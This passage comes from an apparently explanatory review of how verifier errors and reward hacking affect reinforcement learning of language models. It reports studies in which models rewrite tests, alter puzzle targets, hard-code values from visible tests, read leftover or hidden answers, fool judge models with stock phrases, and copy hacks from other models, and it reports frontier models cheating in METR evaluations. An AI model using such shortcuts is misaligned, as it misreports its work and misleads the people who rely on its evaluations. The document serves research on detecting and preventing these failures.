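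This calculation assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rate on every problem, which isn't realistic. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge without a reference answer that rejected 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter. As the model writing the responses got stronger, the share of wrong responses the judge caught fell from 68% to 17%. These figures don't come from training, but they suggest that a judge's accuracy could fall as the policy improves. Certain short phrases can also make many judges approve a response that contains no answer, and a policy can learn to write these phrases.

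### What decides the direction of error

A gap in an answer checker's rules usually causes a false negative, because the checker rejects correct answers written in a form it doesn't recognise. Gaps in a test suite usually cause false positives instead, since a faulty program passes if none of the tests detect its errors.

These general tendencies have many exceptions. Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether a verifier tends to accept wrong answers or reject right ones depends less on its type than on what it checks and who built it. A rule-based verifier, for example, can produce many false positives if it checks the wrong property. On one logic benchmark, the task was to find a general rule, but a fixed program checked only whether the rule's predictions were right, so it accepted a plain list of predictions with no rule behind it.

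The SWE-bench tests show why a test's author matters. They came from code changes by developers who already knew how they had solved the problem and could easily treat their own choices as requirements. Language models that write tests can make similar mistakes. In Rajan's audit, a language model wrote tests to close gaps in existing suites, but 61.9% of them were defective and rejected the reference patch, replacing false positives with false negatives.

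But verifiers written by models can be reliable. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) used Gemini 3.1 Pro to write programs that check proposed counterexamples to mathematical statements. One of the paper's authors independently judged 177 outputs from trained models, of which the programs had accepted 101 and rejected 76, and traced no error to a faulty program. A sample of that size can rule out only error rates above about 1.7% with 95% confidence, but even that rate would be far better than the results for the repair tests. This is probably because mathematical properties have exact definitions, whereas someone who writes a test for a software fix often has to guess which behaviour the description requires.

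## What verifier mistakes do to training

If the verifier accepts one wrong response along with the two correct ones in the earlier group of eight, training reinforces all three equally. Each gets an advantage of about +1.29, and the other five get about −0.77 each. If all eight responses are wrong and the verifier accepts one, that response gets +2.65 and is the only one that training reinforces.

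A single update based on a verifier's mistake changes the model very little. Over thousands of updates, the damage depends on whether the mistakes keep favouring the same kind of response. Mistakes that favour different kinds of response each time largely cancel out. But if a verifier always accepts responses that contain a certain word, the model can learn to write that word.

### Random errors weaken the signal

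Suppose a verifier makes mistakes at fixed rates, whatever the response looks like. It accepts wrong responses at the false-positive rate (FPR) and rejects correct ones at the false-negative rate (FNR). A correct response then earns 1 − FNR on average, and a wrong one earns FPR. The difference between them is

$$J = 1 - \text{FPR} - \text{FNR}$$

GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, so only differences in reward affect the update. With a perfect verifier, the average reward is 1 higher for correct responses than for wrong ones. Random errors reduce this difference to J (Youden's index), the rate at which the verifier accepts correct responses minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones.

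With a false-positive rate of 10% and a false-negative rate of 30%, correct responses earn 0.7 on average and wrong ones earn 0.1, so J, the difference, is 0.6. GRPO also divides by σ, the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that this makes the average gap in advantage between correct and wrong responses J/σ. In a large group where a quarter of the responses are correct, the average reward is 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.25. This happens to equal the average under a perfect verifier, so σ is 0.433 in both cases, and the verifier's mistakes shrink the gap from 1/0.433 = 2.31 to 0.6/0.433 = 1.39.

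If J is 0, the verifier accepts correct and wrong responses equally often, so its rewards contain no information about correctness. If J is negative, it accepts wrong responses more often than correct ones. For example, a verifier that accepts 40% of correct responses and 60% of wrong ones has a J of −0.2, so training on its rewards makes wrong answers more common.

Rad and colleagues turn this into an equation for how the probability $p$ of a wrong response changes during training:

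$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate. Every factor other than J is positive as long as the model gets some responses right and some wrong, so the sign of J alone determines whether errors become rarer or more common. In an experiment that trained Qwen2.5-3B on Python problems with artificially corrupted rewards, accuracy on held-out problems rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative, as the equation predicts.

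Two verifiers with the same J can still train a model at different speeds. According to Gupta and Joshi, when J was 0.3, Rad and colleagues' model scored 16.0 if most errors were false negatives and 14.6 if most were false positives, compared with 20.8 with clean rewards. Dividing by σ may explain why the false positives did more harm. If 15% of responses are correct, a verifier with 10% false positives and 60% false negatives produces a gap of 0.85. Swapping the two rates leaves J at 0.3 but cuts the gap to 0.63, because accepting so many wrong responses makes the rewards more variable.

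### Does noise change only the speed?

According to Rad and colleagues' theory, training with any positive J eventually reaches the same accuracy as training with a perfect verifier, but a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps needed.

The paper's own equations show a larger slowdown late in training. With a perfect verifier, the remaining error eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/t², so cutting it to a hundredth takes ten times as long. With any false negatives, it shrinks in proportion to 1/t, so the same reduction takes a hundred times as long. Real training runs stop long before that, so the final model is worse even if the theory is right. A KL penalty can make the loss permanent, because the policy settles at a point that depends on J.

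Random errors have lowered scores by very different amounts in different experiments. El Mansouri, Seddik and Lahlou (2025), in *Noise-Corrected GRPO*, used a fixed number of passes through the data, a KL penalty and no clipping. Gupta and Joshi report that random flips lowered their models' scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (2025), Lv, Xie and colleagues flipped the rewards on 40% of questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, against 75.9% without noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% flipped, where J is 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning.

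*Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested whether more computation closes the gap, using small Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K. The extra computation went into sampling more responses per prompt, and the gap persisted. Sampling more responses makes each update less erratic but doesn't raise J, so this result is only indirect evidence against a theory about longer training.

The way errors are grouped matters too. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3-8B on MBPP, where the reward is the share of a problem's three tests that the program passes. In their main experiment, they sometimes inverted every test result for a whole group of responses. Inverting a group's results reverses the sign of its advantages, so if this happens with probability $q$, the average advantage is $1-2q$ times the correct one. At $q = 10\%$, nine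 updates push in the right direction for every one in the wrong direction.

The clean runs scored 0.890 out of 1, averaged over two late checkpoints. Inverting up to 20% of groups lowered the score by less than 0.01, inverting 30% lowered it by about 0.02, and inverting 40% lowered it substantially. These estimates are imprecise because each setting had only three to six runs. At 20%, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 0.029 to a gain of 0.018, and it doesn't include the uncertainty from using only 90 validation problems.

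Inverting the rewards of 10% of individual responses lowered the best score to 0.864, compared with 0.891 for inverting 10% of whole groups and 0.900 for clean training. J is 0.8 in both noisy cases, but inverting individual rewards scrambles the ranking within a group, while inverting the whole group only reverses it. Only two runs inverted individual rewards, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

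### Errors that depend on the response

Real verifiers' errors usually follow a pattern. For example, a checker that can't parse a certain notation will reject every answer that uses it. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls an error systematic if it depends on the prompt or on some property of the response. A model can learn to avoid or trigger these errors, so their rates can change during training.

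To study them, Egashira and colleagues used sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which a program can check perfectly, and deliberately added faults to the checker. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo 3 7B for 500 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and used new problems at every step. The table gives accuracy on 500 separate problems, in percent:

| Fault in the checker | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
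| (Before training) | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts half of wrong responses at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects half of correct responses at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects correct responses that use a common formula marker | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

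Egashira and colleagues describe three kinds of damage. In a delay, accuracy lags behind clean training but ends close to it, as in most of the runs with random errors or systematic false negatives. OLMo's 80.0% with random false negatives is an exception, at least within 500 steps. In a plateau, accuracy rises but levels off well below clean training. In a collapse, accuracy falls, often almost to zero. Each row is a separate training run, so Qwen ended at 0.6% with the "python" fault but would have reached 85.6% with a sound checker.

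The checker that accepted near misses caused a plateau because its false-positive rate was close to 100% by about step 50. Most groups then had uniform rewards, which left the model little to learn from. Rewarding the word "Certainly" had a similar effect. The model learned to open with that word and usually went on to do the arithmetic properly, but it got the reward whether or not the answer was right.

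Training improved the plateaued models less than it appears. Without any training, reducing the sampling temperature from 1 to 0.6 raised Qwen's accuracy from 20.6% to 53.3% and OLMo's from 16.2% to 28.3%. Compared with the accuracies at 0.6, the plateaued Qwen models in the table gained only 11 to 16 points, and the plateaued OLMo models gained 26.

With "python" as the trigger, the models began writing Python-like code and making up its output. For the sum above, one response gave −33.054 instead of 79.637. Shao and colleagues had found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B was more accurate on MATH-500 when it wrote code without running it, but on long decimals the same habit led to badly wrong answers.

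The pattern held in three repeated runs and in a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. But a systematic false positive only harms training if the model sometimes produces the output that triggers it. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so the fault had no effect on it.

### Why J doesn't predict the collapse

The "python" checker never rejected a correct response, so its false-negative rate was zero and J could never fall below zero during training. According to the theory of random errors, accuracy should have risen, or at worst stopped rising.

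The theory fails here because it treats all wrong responses alike. Suppose careful arithmetic gets the right answer 20% of the time, while code with an invented output never does, but the verifier always accepts it. Careful arithmetic then earns an average reward of 0.2 and the code earns 1. Training changes how often the model uses each method, so it replaces careful arithmetic with the code, even though each correct response still gets the full reward.

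J can also underestimate how well training will work. In another experiment, the checker rejected every correct answer written in English. At first, this meant rejecting nearly all correct responses, so J was close to zero. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Both then improved at the arithmetic, after a delay.

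A checker with a lower error rate can still produce a less accurate model. Egashira and colleagues changed the checker that accepted near misses so that it accepted them on only one side of the right answer. The new version accepted fewer wrong answers at the start of training, but the models trained with it ended up less accurate, probably because the reward consistently pushed them to overestimate or underestimate.

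To find a better predictor, they measured each trigger's conditional advantage. This is the average advantage that responses containing the trigger would get from a perfect verifier. In the group of eight, a perfect verifier gives correct responses +1.73 and wrong ones −0.58, so a phrase that appears in one of each has a conditional advantage of (1.73 − 0.58)/2, or about +0.58. A phrase that appears only in wrong responses has −0.58. They then trained about 60 OLMo models, each with a different three-token phrase as the trigger. Four of them illustrate the pattern:

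| Trigger phrase | Share of responses before training (%) | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1 | +0.27 | 68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1 | +0.21 | 72 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8 | −0.13 | 2 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9 | −0.14 | 89 |

Phrases associated with correct work became more common and caused plateaus. Phrases associated with wrong answers caused a collapse if they were common at the start, but rarer ones tended to die out before doing any harm. The trigger "Reason step by" comes from the prompt, and the model trained with it ended up repeating the prompt instead of answering.

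At the start of that run, the checker accepted at most about 15% of wrong responses, which puts its J at about 0.85. The run still produced a useless model, while OLMo reached 87.4% with a checker that accepted half of all wrong responses at random and so had a J of only 0.5.

### Judges that approve empty phrases

Some judge models have faults similar to the triggers Egashira and colleagues chose, though nobody planted them. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, gave judges responses containing only a punctuation mark or a stock opening. Gupta and Joshi report that a lone colon can be enough for approval. On average, Llama-3-70B accepted such responses 80.6% of the time, Qwen2.5-72B 66.8% and GPT-4o 14.6%. When a policy trained against a vulnerable judge, 94.26% of its outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:".

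Training can reinforce such a phrase only after the policy happens to produce it, so chance plays a part. In experiments led by Li, which Gupta and Joshi also describe, five of ten otherwise similar runs trained against a judge collapsed on MATH, mostly into empty responses. The collapsed policies had converged on these within about 170 steps.

A scoring rule that looks reasonable can still be exploited, as an easily fooled judge can. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, trained 4-billion-parameter models to explain why a security policy had allowed or blocked an action. One verifier checked whether the factors a model cited were enough to determine the decision but didn't penalize irrelevant ones. The model began citing about eight factors when three were enough. Its reward from this verifier reached 0.940, while an exact measure of the explanations'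 quality fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the exact measure instead raised that measure to 0.871. The researchers argue that auditing a verifier before training can predict which kind of failure it will cause, though the size of the damage varied between their replications.

### Why two papers reach opposite conclusions

Zhu and Kang's *Noisy Data Is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) seems to contradict Plesner and colleagues' claim that an imperfect verifier is good enough. Gupta and Joshi point out that the two papers studied different kinds of error. Plesner and colleagues redrew their random errors each time a problem came up, while Zhu and Kang put the model's own wrong answers in the answer key.

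Suppose a model practises ten questions 20 times each. If the verifier inverts the rewards for 10% of groups at random, each question gets the wrong rewards about twice. If instead one of the ten answer keys is wrong, that question gets the wrong rewards all 20 times, while the other nine are always rewarded correctly. For the question with the wrong key, the verifier rejects every correct response and accepts a mistake the model already tends to make, so J is negative for that question even though it is strongly positive over all ten.

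According to Gupta and Joshi, Zhu and Kang's wrong answer keys lowered scores across five mathematics benchmarks by an average of 1.5 points when 10% of the keys were wrong and 9.8 points when all of them were. "Destructive" is a strong word for a loss of under ten points with no correct keys, and the result fits Shao and colleagues' finding that rewarding a model's common wrong answers can still raise its score. Coverage suffered more, since the trained models did worse than their base model on pass@k for every k above 1.

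Plesner and colleagues say that their artificial noise doesn't represent a verifier's persistent blind spots. They also replaced the tests with judge models that predicted whether a program would pass. The policy's best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704, then fell to 0.652 while the judge's rewards kept rising. Each result comes from a single run, but the result with the smaller judge looks much more like the systematic errors that Egashira and colleagues studied than like random noise.

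### A leaky test suite that did little harm

Persistent false positives don't always ruin training, however. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) tested the false positives that occur naturally in MBPP, which has about three tests per problem. Zhang trained one version of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 problems, rewarding programs that passed the original tests, and a second version using a separate set of about 100 tests per problem. Both versions used the same problems, settings and random seeds, with five runs each. Zhang preregistered the main comparison, publicly fixing the hypothesis and analysis before collecting the data.

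Reward during training was 8.37 points higher with the original tests. Both models improved on held-out problems, which were scored with the larger test sets, and the model trained on the original tests scored only 0.20 points lower than the other. The upper confidence bound on that gap was 0.75 points, within the preregistered margin of 1.5.

About 15% of the rewarded programs failed the larger test set, and this share hardly changed during training. Zhang examined all 2,821 of these failures and estimated that 48% were real bugs, with a 95% interval from 36% to 61%. Many of the others came from faults in the larger test set. The untrained models already produced the same kinds of wrong output, so the weak tests seem to have rewarded existing mistakes without making them more common.

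This probably differs from the "python" result because no single trick worked across the problems. Each problem's weak tests accepted different wrong programs, and a bug that passes one problem's tests is unlikely to pass another's. When correct and buggy programs in the same group both passed, they got the same advantage, so the update didn't favour the buggy ones.

The experiment can't rule out harm in longer runs or larger models. It covered 400 steps with small models, which improved by only two to three points on held-out MBPP problems, so a loss of 0.75 points would be a substantial share of that gain. Two other model families, also with 1 to 1.3 billion parameters, gave similar results.

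### A narrow range of models

In Gupta and Joshi's review, 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model. Few of the trained models had more than 32 billion parameters, most of the tasks were mathematical, and several important results each come from a single run. Studies that use Qwen2.5-Math on MATH-500 or AIME 2024 also have the contamination problem described earlier.

The damage from a verifier error depends on what the model already tends to write. Qwen2.5-7B tolerated random flips that made Llama-3.1-8B collapse, and a trigger that ruined two base models had no effect on an instruction-tuned one. A frontier model might produce a rare trigger more often than these small models, or it might solve so many problems correctly that the trigger offers little advantage, but these experiments tested neither possibility.

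## How models exploit the reward

The trigger words in those experiments were faults that researchers had planted. Ordinary training tasks have faults of their own that a model can learn to exploit. Suppose a model has to write a program that sorts lists of numbers, and a set of tests decides the reward. There are at least four ways to earn the reward without doing the task:

- The model can exploit a property that the check omits. If the tests check only that the output is in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list will pass.
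- It can exploit visible tests. A program that stores the right outputs for the lists in the tests will pass, even if it can't sort any other list.
- It can exploit access to the answer, by handing in a finished solution that someone left on the computer.
- It can exploit access to the checker, by changing the tests so that they accept anything.

Unlike most of the bugs that passed the tests in Zhang's MBPP experiment, these four shortcuts can work on many problems, so training can reinforce them repeatedly.

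Reward hacking in the strict sense happens during training, where the undeserved reward makes the behaviour more common. A trained model can take the same shortcuts in a test, but the test doesn't change its parameters. The model may have learned a shortcut in training or found it during the test, so cheating in a test is only indirect evidence of what training rewarded.

### Listing labels instead of finding a rule

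Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, studied a verifier that doesn't check the main requirement of the task. Each of their puzzles describes some trains and their cars, and labels each train eastbound or westbound. The model has to write a short logical rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". Because many rules can be correct, the usual verifier applies the response to the trains and checks that each one gets the right label, rather than comparing the response with a reference. A list of the labels ("train 0 is eastbound, train 1 is westbound") passes this check, although it contains no rule and can't label a new train.

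To expose such lists, the researchers recheck each response on a copy of the puzzle with different names. Train 0 becomes t1 and its car becomes c1, but the car is still red. The rule about red cars still gives the right labels, but the list fails because the copy has no train 0. They count a response as a shortcut if it passes on the original puzzle and fails on the renamed one. The test uses only the final output, so it works on commercial models whose reasoning is hidden.

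They gave each model 1,000 puzzles at four levels of difficulty. The table shows the results for OpenAI's GPT-5 family on the 250 hardest, with the last two columns calculated from the paper's counts:

| Model | Real rules (%) | Shortcuts (%) | Score if the verifier checked only labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50 | 0.4 | 50 |
| GPT-5-mini, low reasoning effort | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| GPT-5-mini, medium effort | 23 | 7.2 | 30 |
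| GPT-5-mini, high effort | 44 | 23.6 | 68 |
| GPT-5-nano | 3 | 73.6 | 77 |

A verifier that checked only labels would rank GPT-5-nano far above GPT-5, even though GPT-5-nano found hardly any rules.

Across 1,000 puzzles, GPT-5-mini took no shortcuts at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium effort and 84 at high effort (the paper's table adds up to 83). Helff and colleagues suggest that the model may spend some of its extra reasoning on finding shortcuts. But with more reasoning, it also found far more real rules.

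More reasoning doesn't always increase cheating. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) put models in eight situations where they could score well by cheating. All six models tested at both low and high reasoning effort cheated more at high effort, but the error bars overlapped for three of them. Each model also had at least one situation in which more reasoning reduced cheating. Two of Anthropic's Claude models had their highest or joint-highest cheating rates with no reasoning.

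Some of the shortcuts in the train puzzles looked like rules. GPT-5 once wrote that a train is eastbound if it has any of the individual cars on a list. Helff and colleagues interpret this as a sign that training may encourage models to conceal shortcuts. A simpler explanation is that the puzzle asked for a rule and the model put its list in that form.

### Two training runs with different verifiers

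Helff and colleagues report that shortcuts appeared only in models trained with RLVR. This comparison is weaker than it sounds, partly because OpenAI hasn't disclosed how it trained its models and the researchers had to presume which ones used RLVR. The shortcuts were also concentrated in one model, GPT-5-nano, which produced 368 of the roughly 500. Two OLMo 3 models that certainly had RLVR produced none, while OLMo 3.1, which had the same kind of training for longer, produced 13.

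Their training experiment is much better evidence. They took a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model that hadn't yet had reinforcement learning and trained two copies on the train puzzles for about 500 steps. The two runs differed only in the verifier that supplied the reward, which checked labels on the original puzzle for one copy and used renamed puzzles for the other.

For the first 250 steps, the copy trained on the original labels scored about equally well under both verifiers. Its reward then kept climbing while its score on renamed puzzles levelled off. By the end, the reward was about 3.5 points higher out of a maximum of 10, which means that much of the apparent progress came from shortcuts. In the copy trained on renamed puzzles, the difference stayed close to zero.

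This shows that a verifier's omission can cause reward hacking, at least in one small model on one kind of puzzle. The hacking can also begin so late that someone who stopped the first run at step 200 would have seen nothing wrong with the verifier.

### Rewriting the test

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) deliberately gave models access to the checker. They turned Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target, into a programming task with two files. One contains the numbers, the target and a blank space for the expression, and the other contains the test. The model has to return both files, so it can alter the puzzle or the test as well as fill in the blank.

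The researchers can calculate two rewards for every response. The proxy reward is 1 if the returned test accepts the returned expression. The true reward is 1 only if the expression uses the original numbers correctly and reaches the original target. Training uses only the proxy reward and a basic formatting reward. A response counts as a hack if its proxy reward is 1 and its true reward is 0. In one puzzle, the numbers were 6, 83, 96 and 10 and the target was 57. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model tried three expressions, none of which gave 57, and then changed the target to 175, the result of its last expression.

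The researchers trained eight models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. When they applied GRPO directly, only Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to hack. The other six had the same opportunity but got better at the puzzles instead.

Many developers train a model to imitate a stronger model's solutions before starting reinforcement learning, so the researchers tried this too. They collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. But o4-mini had occasionally rewritten the test when it couldn't find an answer. The filter kept the successful hacks because they also passed, and they made up about 1.2% of the remaining examples, or fewer than 200.

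The models still hardly ever hacked after imitating the examples, but reinforcement learning then made hacking much more common. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, which had not hacked without the examples, ended up hacking in more than 96% of their responses, and their true reward fell. Llama-3.1-8B still almost never hacked, while Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%.

Llama-3.2-3B's resistance depended on what share of the examples it imitated were hacks. In another experiment, each model imitated only 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks. Llama-3.2-3B went on to hack about 80% of the time even when the share was 5%. That set contained 100 hacks, fewer than the larger set in which hacks made up 1.2% of examples.

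The examples also influenced which shortcut a model used. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had seen o4-mini's hacks, rewrote the test in nearly all of its own hacks. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned to hack without examples, always hacked by changing the puzzle's target.

When the researchers removed the hacked examples and repeated the training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hardly ever hacked, which confirmed that those examples were the cause. Its true reward reached about 0.78, higher than under any other remedy they tried. Telling the model in the prompt not to change the test also suppressed hacking, but training went badly, and the true reward fell to zero with the stricter wording.

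The researchers had more success with inoculation prompting, where the training prompt tells the model it can use the loophole. The model hacked almost every time with that instruction and almost never after they removed it. It seems to have learned to hack when told about the loophole, so the habit didn't carry over to ordinary prompts.

The original prompt may have encouraged hacking, which is a weakness of the setup. The model was asked for edited versions of both files and told that it would be rewarded only if the test passed, but it wasn't forbidden to change the test. Rewriting the test didn't solve the puzzle, but it didn't violate an explicit instruction.

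### Copying answers from visible tests

Khalifa and colleagues then tested their trained models on HumanEval, showing them up to three tests for each problem and hiding the rest. One problem asks for the largest number smaller than n that divides it evenly. The visible tests used 3 and 7, for which the answer is 1, and one trained model wrote a program that returned 1 for every number.

A program can also pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones because of an ordinary bug. The researchers therefore had another model, GPT-5-nano, look for programs that copied values from the visible tests or returned fixed values chosen to pass them. Among programs that passed the visible tests, the share of such hacks rose from 3% before this training to 38% afterwards for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and from 4% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. On harder LeetCode problems, the trained models' rates were 10% to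 14%.

In the Countdown puzzles, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had learned to rewrite the test, but on the new problems it copied answers from the test. The researchers conclude that models learn a general disposition to exploit rewards as well as particular tricks. This is plausible, but the new problems came in almost the same format, with two files and a statement that the model would be rewarded only if the test passed. The models may have learned only how to behave in tasks that look like these.

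Penalizing hacks during the Countdown training reduced Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's rate on HumanEval from 38% to 15%. That is still five times its original rate, so rewarded hacking may not explain the whole increase. (Even with the largest penalty, though, a hack still earned a quarter of the full reward.)

### Hacking that fails, stops and returns

A model may try to hack its reward before it can do so successfully. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained two models, one with 3 billion parameters and one with 4 billion, on medium and hard LeetCode problems. The models could rewrite the function that tested their programs, but no prompt suggested doing so. In all five runs with each model, hacking went through the same three phases.

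During roughly the first ten steps, many responses rewrote the test. Most of these attempts failed because the new test still contained real checks that the models' own programs couldn't pass. Failed attempts earned little reward, so they became rarer, and from about step 10 to step 25 the models mostly tried to solve the problems properly. The problems were too hard for them, so this earned little reward as well. After about step 25 the models went back to rewriting the test, this time replacing it with one that couldn't fail, and hacking soon dominated.

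Wu and Tang suggest that the models learned from their honest attempts in the middle phase what sort of output would pass. But a rewritten test that can't fail may have appeared by chance in a few responses, which GRPO then strongly reinforced.

Whether the models returned to hacking depended on how much reward they could earn without it. On easy and medium problems, the 4-billion-parameter Phi-4-mini kept solving the problems and never returned to hacking, but the weaker Llama-3.2-3B did return to it. The researchers also limited how many correct responses could contribute to each update, and both models returned to hacking sooner when the limit was lower.

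This fits the train puzzles, where shortcuts were concentrated on the hardest problems. When legitimate solutions are rare, a hack may be the only response in its group with a positive advantage, rather than one of many that earn the same reward. For the same reason, a decline in hacking early in a run is weak evidence that the problem has gone away.

### Reference solutions left on the computer

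In the experiments with rewritable tests, the researchers left the checker open on purpose. *MACO-RL* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes hacking that arose by accident while 27-billion-parameter Qwen models were being trained to use computers for programming and office work. Some tasks required adding a feature to existing software, and copies of the finished code remained in places the model could search.

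In one early run, the model exploited such copies to find the answer in 12.3% of its attempts at these tasks. Those attempts made up 42.8% of the ones that earned a positive reward. The researchers removed the copies they had identified and protected the test files against changes.

This is a single figure from one run, but the run was a real attempt to build a capable model, with no planted fault or hacked examples. The tests may have been sound, but they couldn't show whether the model had written the code or found it.

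### Cheating by frontier models in tests

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) is an early account of this behaviour in frontier models. METR, a research organisation that tests how well AI models can work on their own, found that OpenAI's o3 cheated in several ways. When asked to write a fast program for a graphics processor, o3 submitted code that looked up the correct result, which the scoring system had already calculated, and stopped the scorer from measuring the time properly. On another task, it replaced the evaluator with one that always gave a perfect score.

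How often o3 cheated depended heavily on the task. It cheated in 0.7% of runs on one large collection of tasks and more than 43 times as often on another, including every run of one task. In the second collection, the model could see the whole scoring function, which may have introduced the idea of cheating and made it easier. Those tasks were also harder, which may explain part of the difference. METR warned that it had probably missed many cases.

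At least some of this cheating did not come from misunderstanding what the user wanted. When METR asked o3 whether its plan for the graphics task followed the user's intentions, it answered "no" all ten times. On a different task, instructions not to cheat made almost no difference, and o3 still planned to cheat in most of the 20 attempts it made with each instruction.

By June 2026, cheating had made it difficult to measure what some models could do. METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In some cases it extracted information about hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden code that revealed the expected answer.

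When METR counted these attempts as failures, as it normally does, the estimate was 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40 hours. When it counted them as successes, the estimate was more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gave an estimate of 71 hours, but the interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours because several informative long tasks then had no data.

Counting a cheated task as a failure underestimates the model's ability if the model could have done the task honestly, while counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. METR therefore regards none of the three figures as reliable. It judged from other benchmark scores and the general trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

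A more serious case followed in July 2026, when OpenAI agents hacked the company Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers the incident. According to Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, the agents worked together for days to make an evaluation's scorer accept their cheats.

### Whether training taught the cheating

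METR pointed out in 2025 that models receive no reward for their scores in its tests, and it interpreted their behaviour as a habit learned in similar training environments. o3's behaviour on one programming task supports this interpretation. The model often wrongly assumed that the answers were available somewhere and wrote code to read them. Searching for answers that don't exist can't help in the test, but a model might well do it if such searches had often succeeded in training.

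Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues looked for more systematic evidence by comparing four pairs of open models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. They used the same eight situations as in their comparison of reasoning effort, five of which did not involve programming. In one, the model worked in sales and could reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale. In another, it had to complete several tasks, but the file for one was empty, and it could pass a loose format check by making up an answer.

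In every pair, the later model cheated 32% to 170% more than the earlier one. The increase averaged 301% in the programming situations and 43% in the others. All of these models had practised mathematics and programming problems during reinforcement learning, so the larger increase in programming is consistent with habits from training carrying over most easily to similar tasks.

Part of the increase may come from greater ability, because some of the earlier models couldn't get far enough in the more complicated situations to cheat at all. The increase was smallest between two OLMo 3 models. The earlier one had already been trained to imitate reasoning from models trained with reinforcement learning. The later one was also trained on preferences, so reinforcement learning wasn't the only difference between them. The researchers can't tell whether the models learned to cheat from rewarded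 hacks or whether longer, more goal-directed reasoning makes cheating more likely even after flawless training.

Separating the two would require training the same model twice, once with a sound verifier and once with a faulty one, and comparing its behaviour on unrelated tasks. Helff and colleagues trained the model both ways but tested it only on the train puzzles.

### Spread from one model to another

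A model can also pick up a shortcut from another model's work without being trained itself. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, first trained four open models to hack programming tests. They gave the models synthetic documents about weaknesses in a common testing tool, then ran 500 steps of GRPO on difficult problems. All four models learned to make wrong programs register as passes, although their prompts during reinforcement learning didn't mention hacking.

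The researchers then showed other models code from two of these hacking models, presented as a teammate's work on different problems. After seeing ten examples from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, Claude Opus 4.7 hacked in 84.9% of its submissions and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in 76.5%. Claude Opus 5 did so in 17.4% and GPT-5.5 in 0.4%. Most of the open models also stayed near zero, possibly because they couldn't work out how to reproduce the hack.

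The form of the hack made a large difference. The Qwen model's hack looked like ordinary supporting code for tests, which another programmer might reasonably copy. The second hacker, a Gemma model, used a trick that looked out of place in a solution. Claude Opus 4.7 hacked in only 18.6% of submissions when given ten of the Gemma model's examples. Some of the spread may therefore be careless imitation of a teammate's code, without any intent to cheat.

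The researchers set up chains in which each model saw only the previous model's passing submissions, and hacking sometimes persisted after the first model's turn. Hacks generally became a smaller share of the solutions along the chain, but on hard problems, where few honest solutions passed, some models continued to hack. In one chain of Gemini models, hacking became more common at later steps, and the code included increasingly persuasive justifications for it.

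The first models in these chains had learned about the weaknesses from documents that the researchers wrote for the experiment, so it doesn't show how often such reward-hacking models would arise naturally. Models that had only read the documents, or had only gone through reinforcement learning, caused almost no hacking in other models.

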